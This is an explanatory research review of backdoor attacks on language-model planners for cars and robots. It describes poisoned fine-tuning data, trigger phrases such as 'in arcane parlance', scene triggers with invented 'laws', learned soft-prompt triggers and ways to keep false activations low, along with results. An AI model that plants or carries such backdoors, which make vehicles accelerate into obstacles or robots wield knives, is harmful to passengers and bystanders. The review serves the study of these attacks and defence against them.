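# Backdoors in language-model planners for autonomous driving and embodied robots

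## How language models choose driving maneuvers and robot plans, and what a backdoor in them is

Some cars and robots now use a large language model to decide what to do next. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input and answers in text. When such a model picks a driving maneuver ("slow down", "change to the left lane") or writes the steps by which a robot clears a table, it is the machine's *planner*. A *backdoor* in a planner is a hidden rule that an attacker plants before the machine goes into use. The planner behaves normally until a chosen *trigger* appears, which can be a word, a scene, an object or a piece of retrieved text. The planner then produces the *target behavior*, the output the attacker wanted, such as "accelerate" while a pedestrian is crossing.

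Researchers have studied backdoors in image-recognition models since about 2017, but language-model planners are a newer target. According to *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024), interest in these planners arose because systems that learn from hand-labeled driving data handle rare situations badly, and a model trained on much of the internet may have the common sense those situations require.

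### One decision, from camera to steering wheel

The *perception front end* consists of the cameras, detectors or captioning models that turn the surroundings into input for the planner. When a car on a highway has a stopped vehicle ahead in its lane, the front end produces either an image or a short description that gives the car's lane and speed, the distance to the stopped vehicle, and the gap in the next lane. Software then builds a prompt around this input. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the BALD family of backdoor attacks, labels the parts of the prompt with symbols. The prompt begins with a fixed instruction s₀ that tells the model its job. In-context examples d₁, …, dₖ follow, each containing a past question and its answer for the model to imitate. The prompt ends with the query q₀, the description of the current scene.

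Many systems draw their examples from a *retrieval memory*, a store of past cases or facts. A small separate model converts each stored text and the current scene into lists of numbers, called vectors, and the software picks the entry whose vector is closest in direction to the scene's. Jiao and colleagues used Sentence-BERT for the conversion and took the closest match.

The planner writes a series of reasoning steps and then a final action a₀, such as "change to the left lane". The rest of the car uses only the action, but the steps matter because the action tends to follow from them. A conventional controller turns the action into steering and braking, many times a second, while the planner works on the next scene.

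*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's control loop into four parts. A planning module takes a command such as "clean the kitchen" and sensor data, and breaks the command into steps. A translation module converts the steps into function calls, scripts or motor commands, and the hardware executes them. A feedback loop then signals to the planner whether a step worked, and the planner can revise the remaining steps. The paper notes that "move forward" is harmless in open space but may be disastrous beside a cliff or a person. A filter that reads only the text of a plan therefore cannot tell whether the plan is dangerous.

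### Fitting a general model to the job

The models used in most of the backdoor experiments do this work poorly without *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on data for one task. When Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned three of them, the share of correct maneuvers on highway scenes rose from 69% to 100% for GPT-3.5, from 42% to 100% for LLaMA2-7B and from 61% to 99% for PaLM2. Recorded city scenes were harder, and the shares rose less, from 48% to 72%, 50% to 70% and 66% to 74% respectively. In a household simulator, fine-tuning raised a GPT model's rate of fully completed tasks only from 0.37 to 0.40 over three runs, which is hardly evidence of a gain because the second figure had a spread of 0.17. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and a current one might need less fine-tuning, though carmakers still train their planners on their own driving data.

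Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so developers often use lighter methods. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weight matrices and trains pairs of much smaller matrices, whose products the model adds to the frozen weights. The trained matrices, called an adapter, fit in a small file that people can share and attach to any copy of the same base model. A soft prompt is a short sequence of numerical vectors that the software places before the vectors for the prompt's words. Training adjusts only the soft prompt's vectors, which people can't read as words.

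In-context examples and retrieval do not change the model's weights, so their effect lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. They do not always help. When LLaMA2-7B without fine-tuning was given retrieved cases for the city scenes, it failed to follow the answer format in the long input and scored 2%. An attacker who supplies training data or weights can plant a hidden rule that stays in the model, whereas one who controls only the examples or the memory has to keep the altered text in the prompt.

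### Four designs

The simplest design is a planner that takes only text as input. Perception software writes a description of the scene, and the language model chooses a maneuver from a short list. Early versions drove in a highway simulator and used stored records of their past drives.

A VLM that answers driving questions uses the camera image instead of a written description. Given the image and a question about the safe action, it replies with a sentence. Ni and colleagues describe this as the usual way to use VLMs in driving research, with an ordinary planning module that runs at a much higher rate than the VLM and turns the sentence into control signals. Because the VLM takes camera images as input, a physical object in the street can serve as a trigger.

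Some robot planners write code. The model receives a task and a list of the robot's functions, such as opening or grabbing an object, and writes a short Python program that calls them. The in-context examples matter a good deal because they show the model how the functions fit together. Jiao and colleagues took the set-up of their household tests from one such planner, published by Singh and colleagues in 2023.

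A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and directly outputs joint movements for a robot or a trajectory for a car. A pure VLA produces no intermediate text or code that a person or a filter could read. Carmakers use the term more loosely, and some of their VLAs reason in words before outputting a trajectory.

### Vehicles and robots with such models in 2025 and 2026

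Two Chinese carmakers give a model of this family direct control of driving in cars that people can buy. In March 2026, XPENG (2026) presented VLA 2.0, which combines perception, reasoning and action in one model and skips the usual middle step of translating camera input into language. XPENG classes it as a supervised system, so a human driver remains responsible. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026), the full rollout began on September 22, together with a Lite version for cars with weaker computers. XPENG made the Lite version by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The system may soon operate without a human driver. The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in August, in *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026), that XPENG had qualified to test a robotaxi with this model on Guangzhou roads without a safety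 driver. Volkswagen is the system's first outside customer, so a flaw in the model would affect more than one brand.

Li Auto uses a single multimodal model, MACH VLA, for perception, prediction and planning in what it calls assisted driving. The model went into mass production in the first half of 2026, according to Li Auto's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026). An earlier model, VLA Driver, was already standard on two cars that Li Auto began delivering in August and September 2025. Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) reports that the latest update, which went to cars already on the road, reached nearly one million users. According to 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*, the Li i8, which is already on sale, obeys spoken commands such as "pull over" and "speed up" and sets its speed on some stretches of road from past memories. Attackers use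 both spoken words and stored experience in laboratory backdoor attacks.

Waymo, which carries passengers without a human driver, gives its language model less control over driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two parallel components. A sensor encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A vision-language model (VLM), which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data, interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane past it is free, the VLM can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. A decoder uses the output of both components to generate the trajectory. The car itself runs smaller distilled models. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the VLM's contribution "hints" and describes VLMs as too slow for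 real-time control and lacking in spatial awareness. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and can block it. Because the decoder uses the hints, a corrupted hint could still, in principle, cause a needless detour that breaks no rule. Waymo also lists text prompts among the model's inputs in a conference presentation.

Waymo (2024) presented EMMA, a model built on Gemini that generates trajectories directly from sensor data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes it as a research prototype that was not ready for commercial use. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that use a single network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands, and quotes Waymo's view that systems that rely only on this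 approach don't meet its safety bar.

NVIDIA intends its Alpamayo driving models as large teacher models that developers fine-tune and then distill into their own systems. The Alpamayo models themselves do not run in the car. With each trajectory, the model writes an explanation of why it chose the maneuver, which NVIDIA presents as an aid to auditing. Mitchell (2026), in *Nvidia opens Alpamayo 2 Super for self-driving use*, reported in August that the license now permits commercial fine-tuning and redistribution, so altered copies can also circulate lawfully. NVIDIA's own driving software, in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs a classical safety system in parallel with an end-to-end AI system.

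For humanoid robots, NVIDIA offers Isaac GR00T N1.6, which InfoQ (2026) describes as an open VLA with full-body control. NVIDIA also provides 500,000 recorded robot trajectories for training alongside its open models. XPENG is using its car model's architecture in humanoid robots. Research planners often have a narrower role. SayCan, an early and influential one, weighs the language model's suggestions against what the robot can physically do.

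Neither Jiao and colleagues nor Ni and colleagues attacked any of these products. They worked with general-purpose models and research data.

### The three aims of a backdoor

Jiao and colleagues define the attacker's task by three aims. M₀ is the original model, M′ is the backdoored model, d is the set of in-context examples, q is the query, t is the trigger and r* is the target behavior. L is a loss, which measures how much two answers differ, and E is the average over many inputs.

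- **Fire on the trigger.** The attacker chooses M′ and t to minimize E[ L( M′(d, q, t), r* ) ]. With the trigger present, the backdoored model's answer should be as close as possible to the target behavior.
- **Stay normal without it.** The attacker minimizes E[ L( M′(d, q), M₀(d, q) ) ]. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored model should answer as the untouched one does.
- **Use a trigger that leaves an untouched model unmoved.** The attacker chooses t to minimize E[ L( M₀(d, q, t), M₀(d, q) ) ]. Adding the trigger should make no difference to a model that has no backdoor.

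The third aim separates a planted rule from an input that would mislead any model, which is roughly what jailbreaks and prompt injections are. It also helps the attacker hide, since a phrase that disrupted untouched models would draw attention. Requiring an untouched model to ignore the trigger works better for odd words than for objects. Any competent planner should slow down when a football rolls into the road, so for that trigger the requirement is that an untouched model does not accelerate.

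When the trigger is a scene, the first two aims conflict. A model that has learned to misbehave when it sees a gray trash bin may also misbehave when it sees a green one, and training that suppresses this mistake can also weaken the backdoor.

### Measures and testbeds

The *poisoning rate* is the share of training samples or examples that the attacker has altered. The *attack success rate* measures the first aim and is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behavior. Two figures measure the second aim. *Clean performance* is how well the backdoored system does its normal task when no trigger is present. For driving, this is usually the share of correct maneuvers; for robots, it is the share of tasks completed in full or in part. The *false activation rate* is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the target behavior. Papers abbreviate it as FAR, FTR, FPR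 or False-ASR. For the third aim, Jiao and colleagues measure how much adding the trigger word changes an untouched model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. They call this difference the *benign distinguishability rate*, and a value near zero means that the word has little effect by itself.

Percentages from different papers are often not comparable because their denominators differ. Jiao and colleagues count false activations on near misses, which are scenes built to closely resemble the trigger scene, and get rates between 2% and 42%. Ni and colleagues report 0.3% on real-world data. The difference is weak evidence about which backdoor is better hidden. Success rates also depend on the denominator. One attack through a retrieval memory succeeded 100% of the time when the altered entry was retrieved, but 35.5% of the time over all attempts. Small test sets make comparisons even less reliable.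 Jiao and colleagues' city-scene accuracies are all even percentages, which would fit a test set of 50 scenes. If so, a difference of four percentage points is two scenes.

Four testbeds appear again and again:

- HighwayEnv is a simple simulator of highway traffic in which the planner picks lane changes and speeds.
- nuScenes is a collection of recorded city drives with camera, lidar and radar data.
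- CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator of city driving in which other traffic can react to the car.
- VirtualHome simulates apartments in which an agent carries out household tasks step by step.

Recorded drives, such as those in nuScenes, can show that a planner gave the wrong answer, but the recorded traffic does not react to what the car does. For this reason, Waymo considers such replays insufficient for testing its own cars.

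### Routes into the planner

In every attack of this kind, the attacker first plants the rule, and the trigger later activates it. The table lists these two steps separately.

| Route | What the attacker alters | When | Access needed at the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the instruction | Fine-tuning samples or weights | Before the model goes into use | A way to get the word into the prompt |
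| Described scene or past action | Fine-tuning samples or weights | Before the model goes into use | None to the software; the scene arises by chance or the attacker stages it |
| Object in front of the camera | Fine-tuning images and answers | Before the model goes into use | None to the software; somebody brings the object into view |
| Retrieval memory, knowledge base or function library | Stored entries, sometimes the weights as well | Before the planner looks the entry up | None once the entry is in the store; a matching situation calls it up |
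| In-context examples | Solved tasks in the prompt | After training, before the task arrives | The altered examples must still be in the prompt, and the trigger must appear |
| Shared checkpoint (saved weights that others download) or adapter | The weights | Before the victim's own fine-tuning | Whatever the trigger requires: a word, a scene or an object |

An attacker can combine rows of the table. Jiao and colleagues assume that an attacker fine-tunes a model to contain a backdoor, publishes it on a public platform and attracts users because it performs well on clean inputs. Ni and colleagues assume a supplier with full access to the VLM that a carmaker installs. Huang and colleagues rate attacks that require complete knowledge of a system as the least practical, and attribute them to insiders or leaks. That judgment fits an outsider attacking a finished robot better than it fits a backdoor,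 because whoever supplies the model has full access to it from the start and doesn't need to know anything about the motors.

The last column also depends on the product. Jiao and colleagues treat the word trigger as the only one of their three attacks that requires breaking into the running system, because software writes the whole prompt in their set-up. In a car that takes spoken commands, a passenger might be able to activate the backdoor just by saying the word.

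## Words in the instruction as triggers

The simplest trigger for a language-model planner is a word or phrase in its prompt. The attacker fine-tunes a model on ordinary driving or household examples, plus some that pair an odd phrase with a wrong decision, and then distributes the model. Jiao and colleagues call this word injection, and it was the most reliable of the three attacks in their BALD family.

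### Choosing the phrase and training it in

The attacker has to choose both a phrase and new weights for the model, and the best choice of one depends on the other. Searching for both at once would mean fine-tuning the model again for every candidate phrase. Jiao and colleagues instead tried out phrases in the prompt first, where a failed attempt takes only a few queries. They did this because earlier research suggests that in-context examples affect a model's answers in roughly the way a little fine-tuning would.

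The researchers asked a language model for a rare phrase that has little to do with the scene and doesn't change the answer to the question it appears in. They then put the phrase into poisoned in-context examples and checked that it caused the wrong decision there and had little effect otherwise. Their published examples use the phrase "in arcane parlance". They fine-tuned only after settling on the phrase, using a LoRA adapter for LLaMA2-7B and the commercial fine-tuning services for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2. An attacker therefore doesn't need to see a model's weights if its owner sells fine-tuning.

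The poisoned samples contain false reasoning as well as a wrong action. In the highway task, the planner has to pick the lane with the longer time to collision, which is the number of seconds until the car would hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In one example, the car is in the left lane, where the time to collision is 1.2 seconds. In the right lane, it is 4.2 seconds. A clean model compares the two numbers and moves right.

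With the trigger, the description has the same numbers, but the phrase appears next to the left-lane option. The model still correctly states in its first step that both lanes are available. In the second step, it cites an invented rule, tied to the phrase, that treats the left lane's time as the longer one. The third step follows from the second, and the model chooses the left lane, where the car will reach the vehicle ahead in 1.2 seconds.

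A monitor that checked only whether the action follows from the reasoning would not flag this answer. A monitor that compared the two numbers itself would catch the error, but that works only because the highway task has a formula for the right answer, which city driving lacks.

### Results on three older models

For the highway tests, Jiao and colleagues filled in a text template with values from the simulator. For the city tests, GPT-4 described nuScenes images and supplied the reference decisions. Three people checked ten of the 50 test scenes, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority about nine times out of ten. The attack aimed to make the planner choose the wrong lane on the highway and drive into an obstacle in the city.

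The attack success rate was 100% for all three models on both sets. Clean performance stayed close to that of models fine-tuned without poison:

| Model | Highway, with backdoor | Highway, without | City, with backdoor | City, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2% | 100% | 74% | 72% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 70% |
| PaLM2 | 96.8% | 99.2% | 72% | 74% |

The city differences are only one or two scenes out of 50 and mean very little. In the household simulator, the backdoored GPT model put a knife on the bed every time the trigger phrase appeared. On a set of only ten ordinary tasks, it fully completed 47%, against 40% for the cleanly fine-tuned model. BadChain, an older attack that plants bad in-context examples without changing the weights, succeeded between 6% and 48% of the time on the fine-tuned driving models.

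Jiao and colleagues also claim that the phrase has very little effect on a model without the backdoor. The highway results support this: adding the phrase changed accuracy by at most 4.8 points for the original models and 1.6 for those fine-tuned on clean data. In the city scenes, the change reached 10 points for the original GPT-3.5 and 8 for the fine-tuned PaLM2. The shifts went in both directions, so they are probably noise, but a 50-scene test can't rule out a modest effect.

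All three models are history by now, but later experiments have repeated the attack on newer ones, mostly small open-weight models.

### How much poisoned data it takes

An attacker who trains the whole model can use as much poisoned data as they like, so the poisoning rate matters more for one who can only slip samples into somebody else's training set. Jiao and colleagues found that a rate of 7.5% was enough for nearly 100% attack success on both LLaMA2 and GPT-3.5. In a carmaker's training set of a million examples, that would be 75,000 poisoned ones, which seems hard to hide.

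The number of poisoned examples is probably a better measure of what an attack needs than their percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

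Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and the amount of clean data made little difference. They didn't test planners, but if driving planners behave the same way, the 7.5% figure mostly reflects how small the BALD training sets were, and a large carmaker's data would give less protection than its size suggests. In their pretraining experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, and a developer who keeps updating a model would do such training anyway.

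*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, also used a poisoning rate well below 7.5%. At about 1%, text triggers worked almost every time, including on Qwen2.5-VL. Image triggers were much less reliable. On that model, some methods never exceeded a 37% success rate, while others reached 100%.

### Poisoning only the soft prompt

In BALD, the attacker changes the model itself. This may not be possible for many robots, which send their requests to a general-purpose model on a central server whose weights only the operator can change. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) showed that an attack can work without changing the server's model. They first posted the work as Robo-Troj, and the robotics conference IROS accepted it for 2026.

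The attack uses the soft prompt, a set of vectors (64 in this set-up) that adapts the server's shared model to one robot's job. The robot sends the soft prompt along with a task such as "make coffee", and the model returns a plan. The attacker either trains the soft prompt for the robot's owner or supplies the training data.

F is the frozen server model, P is the soft prompt, x is the task, y is the correct plan, t is a trigger and r* is the harmful plan. As before, L measures how much two answers differ and E is an average. The attack has two steps.

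**Learning which words make good triggers.** Each trigger is two tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The attacker sets up a table π with two rows, one for each position, and a column for every token in the model's vocabulary. Each row holds the probabilities of drawing the different tokens. The attacker then adjusts the table, together with the soft prompt, to minimize

E[ L( F(P, x, t), r* ) ], with t drawn from π.

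Training adjusts the table based on how a small change in it would change the loss. This can't be calculated directly through a draw from a list of tokens, because each token is either picked or not. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation of the draw, called Gumbel-softmax. After training, the table gives high probability to tokens that easily steer the model toward the harmful plan.

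**Planting the backdoor.** The attacker draws a few triggers from the finished table, fixes them, adds them to some of the training tasks, and trains the soft prompt to minimize

E[ L( F(P, x), y ) ] + E[ L( F(P, x, t), r* ) ].

The first term keeps the plans for ordinary tasks correct. The second links every chosen trigger to the harmful plan. F stays fixed in both terms, so inspecting the server's weights would not reveal the backdoor.

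To adjust P, the attacker has to calculate how the loss changes all the way through F, which requires a copy of F's weights during training. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore could not try the method on proprietary models. This version of the attack threatens robots that use an open-weight model on a server, but not those that use a closed model through an ordinary text interface.

Al Nahian and colleagues trained on 5,000 household tasks and tested seven models with two triggers each: GPT2-Large, GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and two models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. Attack success ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The two DeepSeek models had the lowest rates, which Al Nahian and colleagues attribute to their reasoning ability, but a gap of one or two points is weak evidence for that.

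The scoring gives partial credit for the harmful plan's three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand). A plan with only the first two counts as two-thirds of a success, even though many ordinary recipes start with those steps. Partial credit makes little difference at rates this high. Even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps.

### Several triggers in one planner

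An attacker may want more than one trigger, because the others still work if a defender discovers one, and because some detection methods look for a single dominant link between a word and an output. Different triggers can also have different effects. Al Nahian and colleagues trained one planner to cut a hand in response to one trigger and to put a cat on the stove and turn the stove on in response to another. Each trigger worked 99.1% of the time.

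When an attacker uses many triggers, the main difficulty is false activation, in which an unrelated word sets off the harmful plan. Al Nahian and colleagues compared triggers from their learned table with hand-picked ones, some from earlier papers and the rest random, at a poisoning rate of 1%. They measured how well the weakest trigger worked and how often false activation occurred.

| Triggers | Choice of words | Success of the weakest trigger | False activation rate |
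|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hand-picked | 86.7% | 71.6% |
| 10 | Learned | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 20 | Hand-picked | 84.7% | 40.3% |
| 20 | Learned | 98.1% | 1.6% |

A planner that turns violent in response to 72% of stray words would be caught early in testing, so learned triggers are important for hiding the attack. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the gap to what the model can learn from each set of triggers. Hand-picked words have nothing in common, so the model learns to treat any odd word in that position as a trigger. Words drawn from one learned distribution share a pattern that the model can learn.

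The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the whole table. Training on twenty unrelated words should make the model even more likely to react to any odd word than training on ten, yet the false activation rate fell from 71.6% with ten words to 40.3% with twenty. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of keeping the hand-picked triggers and adding clean training examples with other odd words in the same place. Jiao and colleagues use near misses of this sort for their scene triggers. All of these figures come from GPT2-Large, the smallest and weakest of the seven models, and a more capable model might tell twenty arbitrary words apart without help.

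### Household plans in a simulator and on a robot arm

Al Nahian and colleagues measured clean behavior on the seven models by counting harmful steps in plans for untriggered tasks, and at least 99.4% of the plans had none. This is closer to a false activation rate than to a measure of clean performance, because a harmless plan can still fail at its task. To check whether the plans worked, the researchers ran them in VirtualHome on six tasks, such as reading a book and turning on a light, with roughly 65 to 128 samples per task.

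On average, the poisoned planners did slightly better than the clean ones for all five models in this test. The share of plans that reached their goal rose from 68.8% to 70.7% for Llama-2-7B and from 45.9% to 48.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. Results on single tasks changed much more. With the DeepSeek distillation of Llama, success at petting the cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, while Llama-2-7B's success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Training seems to vary a good deal from one run to the next. An owner would have trouble noticing a backdoor from a drop in quality, partly because these planners fail about half the time with or without one.

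These simulator scores cover only tasks without a trigger. The physical evidence for the harmful plans is a demonstration by Al Nahian and colleagues, who mounted a UR5e arm with a gripper on a wheeled base and gave it toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. When they asked it to serve an apple and added the made-up word "herical", the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and moved it toward the hand. They don't report how many attempts they made or how often the robot failed, so the demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan but not how often it would.

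### Ordinary phrases and newer robot models

In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) used the trigger "robot car", a phrase that users might well say unprompted and that is harder to notice than a made-up word. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and a DeepSeek distillation, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 500 clean and 300 poisoned commands. When a user told the "robot car" to move forward, the model ordered a left turn. The attack worked 83% of the time on average, while the models still handled over 93% of clean commands correctly. Xie and Wei-Kocsis also confirmed the behavior on a small physical car. The success rate is lower than BALD's despite a poisoning rate of 37.5%, possibly because the clean commands differ from the triggered ones by as little as one common word.

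Xie and Wei-Kocsis also found that poisoning the reasoning alone was not enough. Their first version taught the model to write the wrong instruction in plain English. The robot's software then asked the model again for a command in the structured format that the motors need, and the model usually went back to what the user had said. The attack worked only once they poisoned the structured command itself. In BALD, the reasoning and the action are parts of one answer, so a false step leads directly to a wrong maneuver. A planner that makes a separate call for the final command may return to the user's original instruction, but only if the attacker has not trained the model for that call.

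Vision-language-action models have no written plan to corrupt, and there is some dispute about whether words can serve as triggers for them. According to *FlowHijack* (2026), these models rely mostly on visual input. Adding "with cup" to an instruction to open a drawer did not disrupt the robot, and the paper infers that a model would probably ignore a text trigger too. This inference is weak because a trigger is supposed to have no effect on an unpoisoned model. That stray words have no effect before poisoning is little evidence of what a model can learn from poisoned data.

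In *AttackVLA* (2025), a text trigger made the robot carry out the attacker's chosen behavior 67% of the time, compared with 46% for a visual trigger and 58% for both together. For driving, *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines text triggers that work across languages with graffiti in the camera's view.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TrapVLA*, planted four trigger phrases in one model, each of which causes a different failure. When the instruction begins with "From the robot's perspective," the gripper closes too early. The other three phrases make it grasp beside the object, let go too soon, or put the object down in the wrong place. All four failures look like ordinary clumsiness to an observer.

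Such small failures are hard to train into a model. The phrase is present for the whole task, but the robot should deviate only briefly (for 23 actions in one example), so the training data from the rest of the task in effect teaches the model to ignore the phrase. Plain poisoning of the model OpenVLA-OFT never produced the early release more than 2% of the time. Adding more backdoor data did not reliably help. As its share rose from 10% to 90%, success at the early-closing failure rose from 69% to 93%, but it dropped to 10% when the share was 50%. Liu and colleagues instead compared the model's outputs for the same moment with and without the phrase, and trained the difference to match the intended deviation when the failure should occur and to stay near zero otherwise. This raised success to between 87% and 99% for all four failures. A newer model, π0.5, learned them nearly as well from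 plain poisoning.

π0.5 was then tested on a real six-jointed arm that moved an eggplant and a cup, with 30 trials for each condition. The chosen failure occurred in 93% to 100% of triggered trials. Without a trigger, the backdoored model succeeded in 93% of the eggplant trials and all of the cup trials, compared with 97% and 100% for a clean model. These measured hardware trials are much stronger evidence than the UR5e demonstration.

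Replacing a word in the phrase with a synonym, such as "viewpoint" for "perspective", lowered the attack's success in simulation by less than two points. So the model had learned something broader than an exact string of words. This helps an attacker who can't control the wording, but it raises the risk of accidental triggering. The clean tests used instructions with no opening phrase, so they don't measure how often a harmless opening would set off a failure.

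### Who could get the word into the prompt

The main objection to word triggers is that someone has to supply the word at the right time. In a car whose software writes the whole prompt, only an intruder in that software could do this, and such an intruder hardly needs a backdoor. In the lane example, they could swap the two times to collision, and a planner without a backdoor would choose the wrong lane. A backdoor is somewhat more convenient because one phrase works in every scene, and the sensor values in the prompt stay correct, so checking them against the sensors would not reveal the attack. But these advantages add little to a break-in that is already serious. Jiao and colleagues say they developed scene triggers because word triggers require manipulating the input in real time.

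The objection is weaker for robots that take commands from people. Al Nahian and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach only the robot's input once it is in use. A visitor in the kitchen can give it a command, and so can anyone with access to an account that sends it tasks. They could ask for the harmful act directly, but a model with safety training might refuse, whereas "serve apple" plus a nonsense word contains nothing to refuse. If commands are spoken, speech recognition may well turn the made-up word into a real one before it reaches the model.

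The company that provides the planner could add the trigger word to the prompts it writes. A simpler option is to put the harmful rule into the system prompt in plain language, which requires no training. *Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) tested this option. In BALD's knowledge injection, the trigger phrase is in an entry stored in the retrieval memory, and the planner's own software copies it into the prompt.

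When the trigger is an ordinary phrase, the victim can activate the backdoor by saying it. Xie and Wei-Kocsis assume an attacker who has no control over prompts at run time and waits for a user to say "robot car". This attacker cannot choose when the backdoor activates. The more common the phrase, the sooner someone will say it during testing, and a robot that turns left for no reason will be sent back. A rarer phrase would go unnoticed in testing but might never come up in use. The small failures in TrapVLA reduce this problem somewhat, because a dropped cup is less likely to prompt an investigation than a car that turns the wrong way.

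## Described scenes and past actions as triggers

A situation can trigger a backdoor, just as a word can. If a planner has been trained to accelerate whenever a gray trash bin is in its lane, an attacker only has to put one there, and the car's perception system will write the trigger into the prompt. Because the prompt describes the scene accurately in ordinary words, a filter for odd phrases won't detect the trigger.

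*Exploring Backdoor Attacks against Large Language Model-based Decision Making* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the BALD paper, calls this scenario manipulation. It was the least reliable of the paper's three attacks, for reasons that apply to most triggers of this kind.

### Making the poisoned scenes

The attacker needs many scenes that differ in everything except the trigger. Jiao and colleagues used Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes, to generate varied scenes in the CARLA simulator of a street with a gray bin ahead. They collected 42 of these and had GPT-4 turn the camera images into a description, a line of reasoning and a decision. They also gave each scene a random speed and navigation instruction, because GPT-4 otherwise tended to choose cautious maneuvers. They instructed GPT-4 to mention a gray bin even if it didn't detect one.

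A language model then rewrote the answers, changing the decision to "accelerate" and adjusting the reasoning to fit. Jiao and colleagues avoided openly malicious text because it can damage a model's safety training more broadly, which might expose the attack. In one sample, the car is moving at 6 mph on a wet street with the bin directly in its path. The rewritten answer looks more like bad judgment than sabotage. Its reasoning is that a driver would usually stop or steer around the bin, but that at such a low speed it is better to get past quickly and keep traffic moving.

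The training data also contain 21 *boundary scenes*, which nearly match the trigger but keep the right decision. To make them, the rewriting model changed the bin's color or replaced the bin with another object, such as a mailbox or a football. On the same wet street with a blue bin, the car slows down.

### Two formats for the reasoning

The model must now learn to choose between opposite maneuvers based on a single adjective. To make this easier, Jiao and colleagues gave the reasoning in the two kinds of example different openings. Both openings name the object in the road and compare it with an invented "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front". For a gray bin, the reasoning states that the law applies and continues in a special mode that ends in "accelerate". For a blue bin or a mailbox, it states that the law does not apply and continues normally.

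This probably works because the opening makes the model state whether the scene matches before it reasons about what to do, so the rest of the answer only has to be consistent with that statement. Without the two openings, the model would have to distinguish the two cases while writing similar reasoning for both.

The method can expose the attack, because the fake law appears in the planner's reasoning even when the scene contains a blue bin and the planner brakes correctly. Anyone who reads the log of such a scene will find the hidden rule stated there. A less conspicuous pair of openings might work as well, but Jiao and colleagues did not try one.

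### Results on the highway and in the city

Jiao and colleagues tested the attack on the same three models and two sets of driving scenes as the word attack. They measured false activation only on boundary scenes.

| Model and scenes | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Clean performance with backdoor | Clean performance without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, highway | 95.1% | 13.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
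| GPT-3.5, city | 78.0% | 12.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, highway | 74.2% | 22.6% | 93.5% | 100% |
| LLaMA2-7B, city | 86.0% | 16.0% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| PaLM2, highway | 100% | 42.0% | 80.6% | 99.2% |
| PaLM2, city | 36.0% | 2.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

The average success rate is 78.2%, ranging from 36% to 100%. The abstract of the paper's later version gives a success rate "exceeding 65%", but PaLM2's rate in the city was lower. PaLM2 also has both the highest and the lowest false activation rate. In the city, its backdoor usually did not activate in either triggered scenes or near misses. On the highway, it activated in every triggered scene but also in 42% of the near misses, so a high success rate alone does not show that a model has learned the intended trigger.

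The backdoor was also easier to notice than the word attack because it reduced performance on clean scenes, which the word attack left almost unchanged. On the highway, GPT-3.5 lost 22 percentage points and PaLM2 nearly 19. The losses in the city were smaller, at two to four scenes out of 50. Jiao and colleagues note that the backdoored models still did better than the same models without fine-tuning. But a carmaker would more likely compare them with other fine-tuned planners, and a planner that chose the wrong lane in a fifth of simple highway scenes would have trouble passing that comparison.

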